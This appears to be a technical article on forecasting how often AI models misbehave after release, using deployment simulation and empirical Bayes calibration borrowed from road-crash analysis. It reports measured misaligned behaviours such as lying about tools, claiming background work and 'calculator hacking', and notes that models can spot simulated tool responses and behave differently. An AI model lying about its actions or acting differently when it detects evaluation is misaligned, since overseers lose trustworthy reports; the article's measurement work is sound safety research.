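AI developers have far fewer cases than road engineers. OpenAI's 60 comparisons of forecast and outcome cover 20 behaviours but only three releases, so anything peculiar to one release affects all 20 of its comparisons. Fitting one regression with a shared slope for all the behaviours would give less erratic estimates than fitting a separate line for each, but it assumes that test scores mean roughly the same thing for extremism as for harassment.

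### Deployment simulation, step by step

Deployment simulation replaces the regression with a direct count. OpenAI's procedure has five steps.

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard everything after it. The part that remains is called a prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
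3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any important ones to the list.
4. Freeze the grader's instructions for each behaviour on the list. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

The first step samples messages rather than conversations, so a long conversation is more likely to be selected than a short one. This is correct for estimating a failure rate per reply.

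The new model writes only one reply in each simulated conversation, so the method cannot show whether it would gradually give in to a user who argued with it for an hour. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. They describe those experiments as preliminary.

The audit in the third step would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues found it in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new behaviour that the simulation could have missed.

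A simulation is also a sample, so the number of failures in it has the same Poisson variation as a count of real failures. If a failure occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, 200,000 simulated replies will contain about 10 cases, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The forecast is then uncertain by about a third, even if the simulation is perfect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages, and estimating the rate of rarer failures requires extrapolation.

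### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The 20 behaviours included disallowed content, such as hate and sexual content, and misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation.

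Williams and colleagues left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, as well as business accounts, the API, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. The measured rates therefore describe ordinary chat and may not hold for products that other companies build on the model.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They could not have adjusted the new forecasts to fit the results. But OpenAI could have used only the March forecasts when deciding whether to release the model.

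After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes, both of which had favoured deployment simulation. A programming error had weakened the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rate look like a worse predictor than it was. They published the results with and without the corrections.

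### Scoring a forecast

The simplest way to measure a forecast's error is to divide the larger of the predicted and true rates by the smaller. If the true rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of 2. This measure is easy to understand, but it gives a rare failure with two or three observed cases as much weight as a common one with thousands.

For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is true. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N replies, the score per reply is:

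−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. On average, the score is lowest when p equals the true rate, so a forecaster does best by reporting an honest estimate.

For rare failures, a forecast of p scores worse than a perfect forecast by about θ · ln(θ/p) + p − θ, where θ is the observed rate K/N. The difference is about 0.19θ for a forecast of half the observed rate and 0.31θ for a forecast of twice the rate. The rule therefore penalizes overestimating by a given factor more than underestimating by that factor, while a cautious safety team might want the opposite.

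The penalty is also proportional to θ. Missing by a factor of 2 on a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies carries a hundred times the penalty of the same miss at 3 per 100,000. That makes sense as a measure of evidence, because a wrong forecast is much easier to detect when the failure is common. But an average over 20 behaviours then depends mainly on the few most common ones.

To compare two methods, Williams and colleagues averaged the differences in their scores across nine categories of behaviour, then applied a sign-flip test. If neither method is better, each difference is equally likely to have had the opposite sign. The test therefore tries all 512 combinations of plus and minus signs and counts how many give an average at least as favourable to simulation as the observed one. It treats the categories as independent, which is doubtful when the same simulation produces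 all the forecasts.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Across the 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This overstates how good the predictions were, because it mostly reflects that some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

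The results on direction are better evidence, since a forecast that repeats the previous rate always predicts no change. In 13 cases, the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a Challenging Prompts score was available. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where every model had scored zero. Without those three cases, simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7. Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study in a forum post, but only four of the 13 cases come from that release.

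When the change was smaller than 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 8 of 14 cases and the test prompts did so in 9, little better than chance. Developers can't know before release which behaviours will change a lot, so a small predicted rise is weak evidence that a behaviour will become more common.

The formal comparisons of predicted rates for GPT-5.4 were less favourable to deployment simulation. The table gives the p-values for the claim that simulation is the better method, with small values supporting the claim.

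| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Against the previous model's rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Revised, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Simulation scored slightly better than the previous model's rate at the second stage and slightly worse at the other two, but all three differences could easily be due to chance. Three behaviours largely decided the final comparison. Fabricated facts added 0.0010 to simulation's relative score, where a positive number means simulation did worse, and lying about tools subtracted almost as much. Calculator hacking, where simulation was off by a factor of 21, added 0.0006. No other behaviour changed the total by more than 0.00014. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored nearly the same.

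The final p-value against Challenging Prompts is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes. The competing forecasts were also weak. More than a third of simulation's total advantage comes from the non-violent crime forecast, which the regression extrapolated from a score of zero.

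Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better in the cases that mattered, where rates changed substantially. Judged by the ratio of predicted to actual rates, it predicted better than the previous rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This pattern is partly built in, because the previous rate is by definition nearly right when a rate barely changes and wrong when it changes a lot. Still, the result for those 11 behaviours shows that simulation picked up many of the large changes, which the previous rate could never do.

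### Where the errors come from

A simulated forecast can go wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because users of the new model have different conversations from users of the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running a third set of replies, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. Write r(A → B) for the failure rate when model A answers prefixes from model B's conversations, and r(A) for model A's real rate. Then:

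r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The left side is the forecast divided by the outcome. The first factor on the right is the error from the setting, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same in its numerator and denominator. The second factor is the error from the change in conversations. The two errors can partly cancel. In a hypothetical case where the setting halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is 0.75 times the outcome, which is closer than either error alone would make it.

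The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setting, the worst miss for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold, so the setting must account for at least a factor of 8 in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed the mismatch.

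The other error is harder to remove because users find new things to do with a better model. Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage. They later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been a better choice, because failure rates drift during a model's life.

Agents make both problems worse, because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 internal coding runs, giving the simulating model the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then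 compared each simulated run with a real one and picked which was real. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

That result may not hold for newer models. In the same kind of comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model itself was the judge and picked the simulated run as the real one 42% of the time. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in invented tool responses can reveal the simulation to the model and change its behavior.

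For the GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI reduced the error from the simulated setting by running both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same GPT-5.5 conversations. A flaw that affected both models equally would then cancel out in the ratio of their simulated rates. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its real ones and found a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the error from the simulated setting, so they are not comparable with the median error of 1.5-fold that OpenAI reports for its full forecasts of earlier models.

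### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher failure rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

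An outsider usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and some failures are hard to identify without it, such as when a model states something it has reasoned to be false. When the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the average prediction error for misaligned behaviour was 3.1-fold, compared with 2.5-fold when it was visible, but the difference could be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined where public data fail to predict real rates. Their analysis, which covered two additional models, found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. It is therefore unsurprising that errors for the six behaviours most closely tied to agent work, such as lying about tools, were about 37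 times as large as those for the others. But the paper also reports an average error of 3.6-fold across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six, so the two figures must come from different calculations.

WildChat may still be useful for comparing companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 of its prompts. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. This could be because ordinary chats contain evidence about serious misbehaviour, or because both methods mostly measure common faults. Either way, outsiders can't get a failure rate from these results, because it has to come from the developer's own data.

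### Choosing a predictor

OpenAI published its rates for nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, so the predictors can be compared directly. Each entry in the table is the typical factor by which the forecasts missed, calculated from the published rates as the geometric mean over the nine categories. The last column uses the idea behind the GPT-5.6 forecasts, which is to multiply the previous model's real rate by the change between the two simulations.

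| New model | Previous model's rate | Deployment simulation | Previous rate × simulated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| All three | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The best method was different for each release. Several categories rose sharply with GPT-5.1, and the previous rate predicted none of these increases. Fewer categories changed much with GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted some large falls that never happened. The mixed method never does as badly as either of the other methods did on its worst release, but it multiplies and divides three noisy counts, and over all 27 cases it is about as accurate as simulation.

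For a minor update to a chatbot, the previous version's failure rate is a reasonable forecast and takes almost no work. Simulation is worth the effort when the new model differs more from the old one. The audit alone may justify it, because an audit can reveal new kinds of failure and the previous rate cannot. Test prompts are most useful for severe failures that a simulation is unlikely to contain. Developers should use the scores from these prompts to compare versions of a model and be very cautious about converting them into rates.

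A developer with enough past releases could estimate how much weight to give the previous release's failure rate and the simulated rate by regressing real rates on both, much as road engineers predict crashes from traffic and lane width. This requires forecasts from different releases to be comparable. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after forecasting GPT-5.5's failure rates that it could not fairly check those forecasts against what happened. A developer that improves its simulation should therefore rerun the new version on old releases to measure how far its forecasts are from the real rates.

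## Measuring how far past predictions missed

A developer with a record of past forecasts can divide each rate it later measured by the rate it had predicted. The average of these ratios is the calibration factor, m, and multiplying a new forecast by m corrects for the usual error. Even after this correction, a new forecast deserves less trust if the past ratios range from 0.1 to 10 than if they all lie near m. The shape, k, measures how tightly the ratios cluster, and a higher k means a more dependable forecast.

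### Correcting the average error

Road engineers calculate a similar factor when they apply a model built on crash data from other places. *Data-Driven Safety Training*, by Sun, Edara and Adu-Gyamfi, gives the example of a 2.18-mile stretch of US Route 50 in Centertown, Missouri. The national model predicts 9.83 crashes there in three years. Missouri's calibration factor for this kind of road is 0.74, because such roads in the state have had fewer crashes than the model predicts. The corrected prediction is 9.83 × 0.74 = 7.27 crashes.

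A factor below 1 could reflect Missouri's rules for reporting accidents rather than safer roads. The Highway Safety Manual's *Appendix to HSM Part C* (2009), a draft of the standard American guide, lists reporting rules among the reasons for differences between states, along with climate, drivers and animals. The factor corrects for any consistent error, whatever the cause.

Engineers calculate the factor by dividing the total number of observed crashes by the total predicted. In a worked example from the Federal Highway Administration, ten corridors had 328 crashes where a model predicted 360.25, which gives a factor of 0.910. The manual recommends using 30 to 50 sites that together have at least 100 crashes a year, and recalculating the factor every two or three years. Under its guidance, engineers also choose the sites without regard to their crash counts, a rule an AI developer would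 break if it kept only its memorable misses.

Dividing total observed incidents by total predicted incidents gives the most weight to the busiest sites. Averaging the individual ratios instead gives every forecast the same weight, which suits a developer that cares about rare failures as well as common ones. But when a forecast is very small, its ratio can be very large by chance.

### Separating forecast error from counting noise

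Part of the variation between ratios is Poisson noise in the observed counts, which would remain even if every forecast were perfect. The analyst has to subtract this noise, as in the rail-crossing example, because k should describe only how much the true rates vary around the forecasts.

Let f be the count that the uncorrected forecast implies (the predicted rate times the exposure) and x the observed count, so that the ratio is x/f. The gamma-Poisson model assumes that the true rate, divided by the predicted rate, follows a gamma distribution with mean m and variance m²/k. The count x then has a Poisson distribution around the true rate times the exposure. On average that mean is m·f, and so is the Poisson variance. Dividing x by f divides the variance by f², which leaves m/f. Adding the two parts gives:

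variance of the ratios = m²/k + average of m/f

and therefore:

k = m² / (variance of the ratios − average of m/f)

This is the method of moments, which sets a model's mean and variance equal to those in the data and solves for the unknowns. A gamma distribution with shape k has a standard deviation of 1/√k times its mean, so a k of 4 means that true rates typically differ from the corrected forecast by about 50%. A Poisson count of 4 has the same relative scatter, which is why a prediction with shape k counts for as much as k observed events.

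If the ratios vary less than they would from counting noise alone, the formula gives a negative k. Analysts usually treat this as an infinite k, which would mean that every corrected forecast is exactly right. A few pairs are not enough evidence for that conclusion.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues published predicted and realised rates, but not m or k. The estimates in this section are calculated from those rates. The table shows the 18 forecasts of disallowed content that deployment simulation made for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with rates per 100,000 replies.

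| Behaviour | GPT-5.1 predicted | GPT-5.1 realised | Ratio | GPT-5.2 predicted | GPT-5.2 realised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.54 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Self-harm | 6.2 | 5.5 | 0.89 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 3.85 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 4.6 | 9.4 | 2.04 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 0.73 |
| Violence | 10.5 | 11.3 | 1.08 | 5.6 | 11.4 | 2.04 |
| Help with violent crime | 14.3 | 19.7 | 1.38 | 6.2 | 24.9 | 4.02 |
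| Help with non-violent crime | 21.3 | 23.6 | 1.11 | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.59 |
| Hate | 20.2 | 38.0 | 1.88 | 27.6 | 17.8 | 0.64 |
| Harassment | 38.6 | 70.4 | 1.82 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 1.92 |
| Sexual content | 65.0 | 53.0 | 0.82 | 37.8 | 88.7 | 2.35 |

The forecast was too low in 12 of the 18 cases, and the ratios average 1.63. Their variance is 1.023. With about 200,000 graded replies from each model, f is twice the predicted rate in the table. It ranges from 2.6 for the rarest behaviours to 130 for sexual content, and m/f averages 0.161. So:

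k = 1.63² / (1.023 − 0.161) = 3.1

Without the subtraction, k would be 2.6. The difference is small because 200,000 conversations contain enough failures to measure most of the rates fairly well. With 10,000 conversations per model, counting noise would have added about 3.2 to the variance, and the 0.86 that comes from the forecasts would have been very hard to detect with only 18 pairs.

With m at 1.6 and k at 3, the gamma distribution puts 80% of true rates between 0.6 and 2.9 times the uncorrected forecast. Fifteen of the 18 observed ratios fall in that range.

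Dividing the totals, as the road manual does, gives a factor of 1.42 instead of 1.63. The factors differ because the smallest forecasts were most often too low. The eight forecasts below 10 per 100,000 have an average ratio of 1.96, and the other ten average 1.36. Luck would produce some of this pattern, since a forecast can be low because the simulation happened to contain few failures.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 give a fair test of both factors, because neither factor was calculated from them. For the same nine behaviours, the uncorrected forecasts total 24% less than the realised rates. Multiplying by 1.63 makes the total 23% too high, and multiplying by 1.42 makes it 7% too high. The typical error on a single behaviour barely changes. It is 1.48-fold without correction, 1.47-fold with the larger factor and 1.42-fold with the smaller. This is because calibration corrects only the error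 that the forecasts share, and most of their error on individual behaviours is not shared. One release is too little evidence to prefer the smaller factor, but a developer should compute both and be wary if they differ greatly.

### Maximum likelihood

The usual alternative to the method of moments is to find the m and k that make the observed counts most probable. When rates follow a gamma distribution and counts are Poisson given the rate, the counts have a negative binomial distribution:

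P(x) = Γ(x + k) / (Γ(k) · x!) × (k/(k + μ))^k × (μ/(k + μ))^x

Here μ is m·f, the expected count after correction, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. A computer tries pairs of values for m and k, multiplies the 18 probabilities together for each pair, and keeps the pair with the largest product. According to the National Academies' *Calibration and Development of State-DOT-Specific Safety Performance Functions* (2024), engineers generally use negative binomial regression to fit the road manual's prediction models as well.

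For the 18 pairs, maximum likelihood gives m = 1.58 and k = 3.9. This k is higher than the method of moments estimate because that method squares each ratio's distance from the average, which gives the two ratios near 4 a lot of influence. Maximum likelihood also accounts for how much information each count provides, whereas the method of moments treats a ratio based on two failures the same as one based on a hundred.

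The approach doesn't require knowing how the forecasts were made. Muralidharan and Najmi (2015), in *Second Order Calibration*, applied it at Google to a machine-learning system that predicts how often people will click on an advertisement. They sorted tens of billions of query-advertisement pairs into bins with similar predictions, then fitted a gamma distribution to each bin by maximum likelihood. Fitting each bin separately lets m and k change with the size of the prediction, but a dataset of 18 pairs is too small for this. They could also use the fit to determine whether bad predictions came from noise in the clicks or from a poor system that engineers could improve.

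Muralidharan and Najmi require that the system not learn from the same clicks that later test it. Road engineers often break this rule. Texas A&M University's *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021) points out that they use the same sites' crashes to fit the prediction and then to adjust it. Deployment simulation avoids the problem because the forecast for a new model uses none of that model's real replies. The developer still has to exclude the failure it is estimating from the pairs that determine m and k.

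### What one gross miss does

The GPT-5.4 forecasts cover 20 behaviours, including nine kinds of misaligned behaviour missing from the first table. With about 700,000 graded replies, counting noise is almost negligible. The next table gives the method-of-moments estimates.

| Forecasts used | Pairs | m | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, disallowed content | 18 | 1.63 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4, all behaviours | 20 | 2.43 | 0.3 |
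| GPT-5.4, without calculator hacking | 19 | 1.47 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4, disallowed content | 11 | 1.65 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4, misaligned behaviour | 9 | 3.38 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4, misaligned behaviour without calculator hacking | 8 | 1.22 | 2.8 |

Nineteen of the behaviours agree well with the earlier releases. Adding calculator hacking cuts k by a factor of ten, because its ratio of 20.7 is so far from the others that it accounts for 92% of the sum of squared deviations from the average. The variance and k then depend almost entirely on this one failure.

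The resulting fit describes the other 19 forecasts poorly. Its calibration factor of 2.43 is too high for 16 of them. With a k of 0.3, a forecast counts for only about a third as much as one observed event, so the developer would almost ignore it after the first incident. A gamma distribution with such a small k also puts many rates close to zero. Under this fit, 47% of true rates should be less than half the forecast, but the lowest of the 20 realised rates, for self-harm, was 0.67 times the forecast.

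Maximum likelihood is less affected, with k falling from about 4 to just over 1, but that value describes neither the 19 ordinary misses nor the very large one. Leaving out calculator hacking causes the opposite problem, because with k at 3.2 a ratio of 20 is practically impossible under the model, even though one has just been observed.

The data therefore seem to show two kinds of forecast error, an ordinary one of about a factor of two and an occasional breakdown of the simulation. A developer can estimate m and k from the ordinary misses and separately record how often breakdowns occur, then represent both with a mixture of two gamma distributions. It must not delete the bad pair without recording it as a breakdown. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on their forecasts. OpenAI's later fix to its simulation software makes another breakdown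 less likely only if it removed the real cause and nothing else breaks.

### Choosing the reference group

The hypothetical developer's corrected forecast depends heavily on which past forecasts it uses. Its uncorrected forecast was 4 false claims of having run code per month. Correcting this with the 18 disallowed-content pairs would raise it to 6.5. Using the eight ordinary misses on misaligned behaviour, which resemble the developer's problem more closely, would raise it only to 4.9, but adding calculator hacking to those eight would raise it to 13.5.

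The cases in a narrow group are more relevant, but there are fewer of them. The University of Strathclyde's *Empirical Bayes methods to support risk analysis* describes pooling data from several sources to increase the sample and reduce error, and lists research on making such a pool more uniform. The road manual makes a similar compromise by calibrating each type of road separately but suggesting separate factors for mountains and plains only in large states with varied terrain.

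Pooling groups whose forecasts err by different amounts makes the ratios vary more, which lowers k. Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, notes that the k of pooled data is nearly always below the average k of the separate groups. Pooling hardly lowers k for the ordinary GPT-5.4 misses. The k for all 19 is 3.2, about the average of 3.7 for disallowed content and 2.8 for misaligned behaviour, which is a reason to pool the two groups.

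The gross miss is a better argument for separating the groups, because it was among the nine forecasts of misaligned behaviour, and none of the 29 forecasts of disallowed content missed by anything like as much. But if all 38 forecasts had been equally likely to miss this badly, there would still have been a 24% chance (9/38) that the one that did was among those nine. Grouping the behaviours that involve tools doesn't isolate the problem either. Calculator hacking misuses a browser, but the forecast for lying about tools was among the most accurate of the 20, at 198.2 per 100,000 against an actual rate of 206.8.

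Pooling the 37 ordinary misses from all three releases gives m = 1.5 and k = 3.2. This seems the most sensible choice for the developer until it has more cases of its own, and it raises the forecast from 4 to about 6 a month.

Deciding what counts as one case is subtler. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Using Empirical Bayes to approximate posteriors for large "black box" estimators* describes this difficulty for advertisements. Google treated each query-advertisement pair as a case with one click rate, although the rate also depends on the user and the time of day. The post admits to having no fully satisfying answer. For language models, the natural case is one behaviour in one release, even though failure rates change while a release is in use.

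The right k may also depend on how broad the behaviour is. In *Overdispersion in modelling accidents on road sections and in empirical bayes estimation*, Hauer shows that very short road sections distort the fit when every section has the same k. He instead makes k proportional to length, which is reasonable if the errors on different stretches of a long road partly cancel. Similarly, a broad category such as harassment may deserve a higher k than a single trick such as calculator hacking. Doubling the number of replies does not justify a higher k, because the forecast is wrong by the same factor in all of them.

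### How uncertain k is

With only eighteen pairs, the estimates are imprecise. The standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 2 to 8 for the maximum-likelihood estimate of 3.9. With an expected count of 4, the forecast would get a third of the weight in the combined estimate at the low end of that range and two thirds at the high end. Removing just two pairs, self-harm and help with violent crime in GPT-5.2, raises the method-of-moments estimate from 3.1 to 7.1.

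Estimates of k are also usually too high, because a small sample often contains none of the extreme values that would have lowered k. Lloyd-Smith found this by simulating 10,000 sets of counts for each of many combinations of mean, k and sample size, and fitting k to each set by maximum likelihood. Estimates from samples of 10 were unreliable, but samples of 100 or more gave accurate estimates when k was 1 or less. The bias was larger for larger k and smaller for larger average counts, so OpenAI's data are better than Lloyd-Smith's in one respect and worse in the other. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts show the risk of relying on a small sample, since nothing in them suggested that a 21-fold miss was possible.

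Incomplete records can also bias k. Lloyd-Smith found that the estimate of k stays about right when a random share of all events is missing, but is too high when cases with a count of zero are left out, however large the sample. A developer should therefore keep its forecasts of failures that never happened. Rounding k down is prudent because too high a k makes a developer slow to raise its estimated failure rate after a month with more failures than predicted.

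The 95% range also assumes that the 18 misses are independent, although each release's nine forecasts share a simulation. The average ratios for the nine behaviours were 1.39 for GPT-5.1, 1.86 for GPT-5.2 and 1.49 for GPT-5.4. These averages differ no more than they would if the misses were independent, although three releases make a weak test. The spread of the ratios changed much more, with separate estimates of k of 21 for GPT-5.1, 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4. A developer that had checked only GPT-5.1 would have given each of its next forecasts the weight of 21 events, and one of those forecasts missed by a factor of four.

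Forecasts for the same behaviour can also miss by a similar factor each time. Real harassment rates were 1.82, 1.92 and 1.74 times the forecast in the three releases, so harassment may need its own correction factor of about 1.8. The ratios for hate varied more, at 1.88, 0.64 and 1.55. Harassment had the steadiest ratios of the nine behaviours, so they will look steady partly by chance.

Finally, forecasts can rest on very few events. GPT-5.2's forecast for self-harm was 1.3 per 100,000, which is what OpenAI's smoothing formula gives for two simulated failures in about 190,000 replies. The ratio was 3.85, but it would have been 2.7 with three simulated failures and 6.3 with one. Such noise raises m as well as the variance, because a forecast that is too low by chance increases the ratio by more than an equally large error in the other direction reduces it.

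Unlike counting noise, this noise should not be subtracted, because it is a real defect of the forecast that the next one may share. It also means that no single k suits every forecast. A prediction based on two simulated failures can hardly count for more than two or three observed ones, however good the simulation is, while one based on a hundred might count for more than the average. In OpenAI's data, this noise has little effect on the overall estimate, because the large miss on violent crime remains even without the four forecasts below 5 per 100,000. Dropping them gives m = 1.5 and k = 2.9.

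### Two meanings of "overdispersion parameter"

Lloyd-Smith warns that "dispersion parameter" can refer to k or to 1/k, so anyone who borrows a formula from a manual has to check what its "overdispersion parameter" means. Sun and colleagues treat overdispersion as a sign that a prediction is unreliable, so a higher value gives the prediction less weight, as 1/k does. In *Before-After Crash Analysis* (2004), a primer for Montana's transport department, Powers and Carson call their parameter φ and give the prediction a weight of 1/(1 + prediction/φ). A higher φ gives the prediction more weight, so their φ is k.

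Confusing k with 1/k can badly skew an estimate. With a k of 3 and an expected count of 4, the prediction should get a weight of 3/(3 + 4), or 43%. Someone who entered the 3 in a formula that takes 1/k would give it a weight of 1/(1 + 3 × 4), or 8%.

The Montana primer seems to use φ for both k and 1/k. It treats a φ significantly different from zero as evidence of overdispersion, which makes sense if φ is 1/k, which is zero for Poisson counts, but not if φ is k, which is infinite for them. For interstate highways the fitted φ is 0.078. Before the primer's adjustment for road length, a predicted count of 4 would get a weight of 2% if φ is k and 76% if φ is 1/k.

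The formula for the variance of the counts shows which definition of the parameter applies. If the variance is μ + μ²/k, the parameter is the shape k, and a large value means a dependable forecast. If the formula multiplies μ² by the parameter instead, the parameter is 1/k.

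## Combining the prediction with the observed count

The hypothetical developer forecast 4 false claims of having run code per month. Its record of past misses (m = 1.5, k = 3.2) corrects that to about 6, and reviewers then found 12. The combined estimate is a weighted average of the corrected forecast μ and the observed count x:

estimate = w · μ + (1 − w) · x, where w = k/(k + μ)

Here the forecast gets a weight of 3.2/(3.2 + 6), or 35%, and the count gets the other 65%. The estimate is 0.35 × 6 + 0.65 × 12 = 9.9, so the developer should expect about 10 such claims next month if nothing changes.

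Treating the forecast as a record of earlier failures gives the same answer. A shape of 3.2 counts as 3.2 failures, which would take 0.53 months to occur at 6 a month. Adding the 12 failures from the observed month gives 15.2 failures in 1.53 months, or 9.9 a month.

### Deriving the formula

Let λ be the true expected number of failures over the exposure that the developer observed. A gamma prior with shape k and mean μ gives each possible λ a density proportional to

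λ^(k − 1) · e^(−(k/μ)λ)

The Poisson probability of observing x failures, given λ, is proportional to

λ^x · e^(−λ)

(The x! in the full formula is the same for every λ, so we can ignore it.) Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which means adding the exponents:

λ^(k + x − 1) · e^(−(k/μ + 1)λ)

This is another gamma distribution. Its shape has risen from k to k + x, and its rate parameter, the number that multiplies λ in the exponent, has risen from k/μ to k/μ + 1. The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate parameter, so the posterior mean is

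(k + x) / (k/μ + 1) = (k + x) · μ/(k + μ) = [k/(k + μ)] · μ + [μ/(k + μ)] · x

The last expression is the weighted average.

Carriquiry and Pawlovich (2004), in *From Empirical Bayes to Full Bayes*, derive this update for crashes at road junctions. They also describe a version that doesn't assume a gamma distribution and instead uses the weights that minimise the expected squared error. The count's weight is then the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. In the gamma-Poisson model, the true counts have variance μ²/k around the forecast and the Poisson noise has an average variance of μ, so the count's weight is (μ²/k)/(μ²/k + μ), which simplifies to μ/(k + μ), as before. The formula therefore gives the best weighted average even if the true rates don't follow a gamma distribution, as long as m and k describe their mean and spread correctly.

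Published versions of these formulas can contain errors, so they are worth checking before use. Carriquiry and Pawlovich print the weight with a mistaken square root, which gives a junction's own record a weight of 0.69 when their variances imply 0.5. The error makes little difference in their example because they average two similar figures, 1.07 and 1.04. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), a study of roads in Ohio, gives an example with 4 predicted crashes, 12 observed and a k of 5, and correctly arrives at about 7.5. But the gamma prior it states has shape μ/k, which would give 10.7. The correct prior has shape k and rate k/μ.

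### Why the weight shifts as exposure grows

Doubling the exposure doubles μ but does not change k, so the forecast's weight, k/(k + μ), falls. The forecast and the count get equal weight when μ equals k, and the count gets more weight when μ exceeds k.

This example applies the formula to rates that Williams and colleagues published. For hateful content from GPT-5.4, deployment simulation predicted 25.1 cases per 100,000 replies. Multiplying by 1.63, the calibration factor from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, gives 40.9 per 100,000. With k rounded to 3, the observed count gets more weight than the forecast once μ, the expected number of cases, exceeds 3, which takes about 7,300 replies. For a failure a hundred times rarer, it would take about 730,000 replies.

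Suppose, as an invented example, that graders found 8 cases in the first 10,000 replies. The corrected forecast for 10,000 replies is μ = 4.1, so w is 3/7.1, or 42%. The estimate is therefore 6.3 cases, or 63 per 100,000, whereas the count alone would have given 80 per 100,000.

OpenAI eventually measured a rate of 39.0, so the corrected forecast was almost exactly right and averaging it with the count made it worse. Finding eight cases would have been bad luck, because at that rate there is only a 4.5% chance of 8 or more in 10,000 replies. But a developer with 10,000 replies couldn't have known whether the count or the forecast was wrong, and averaging removed about 40% of the count's error.

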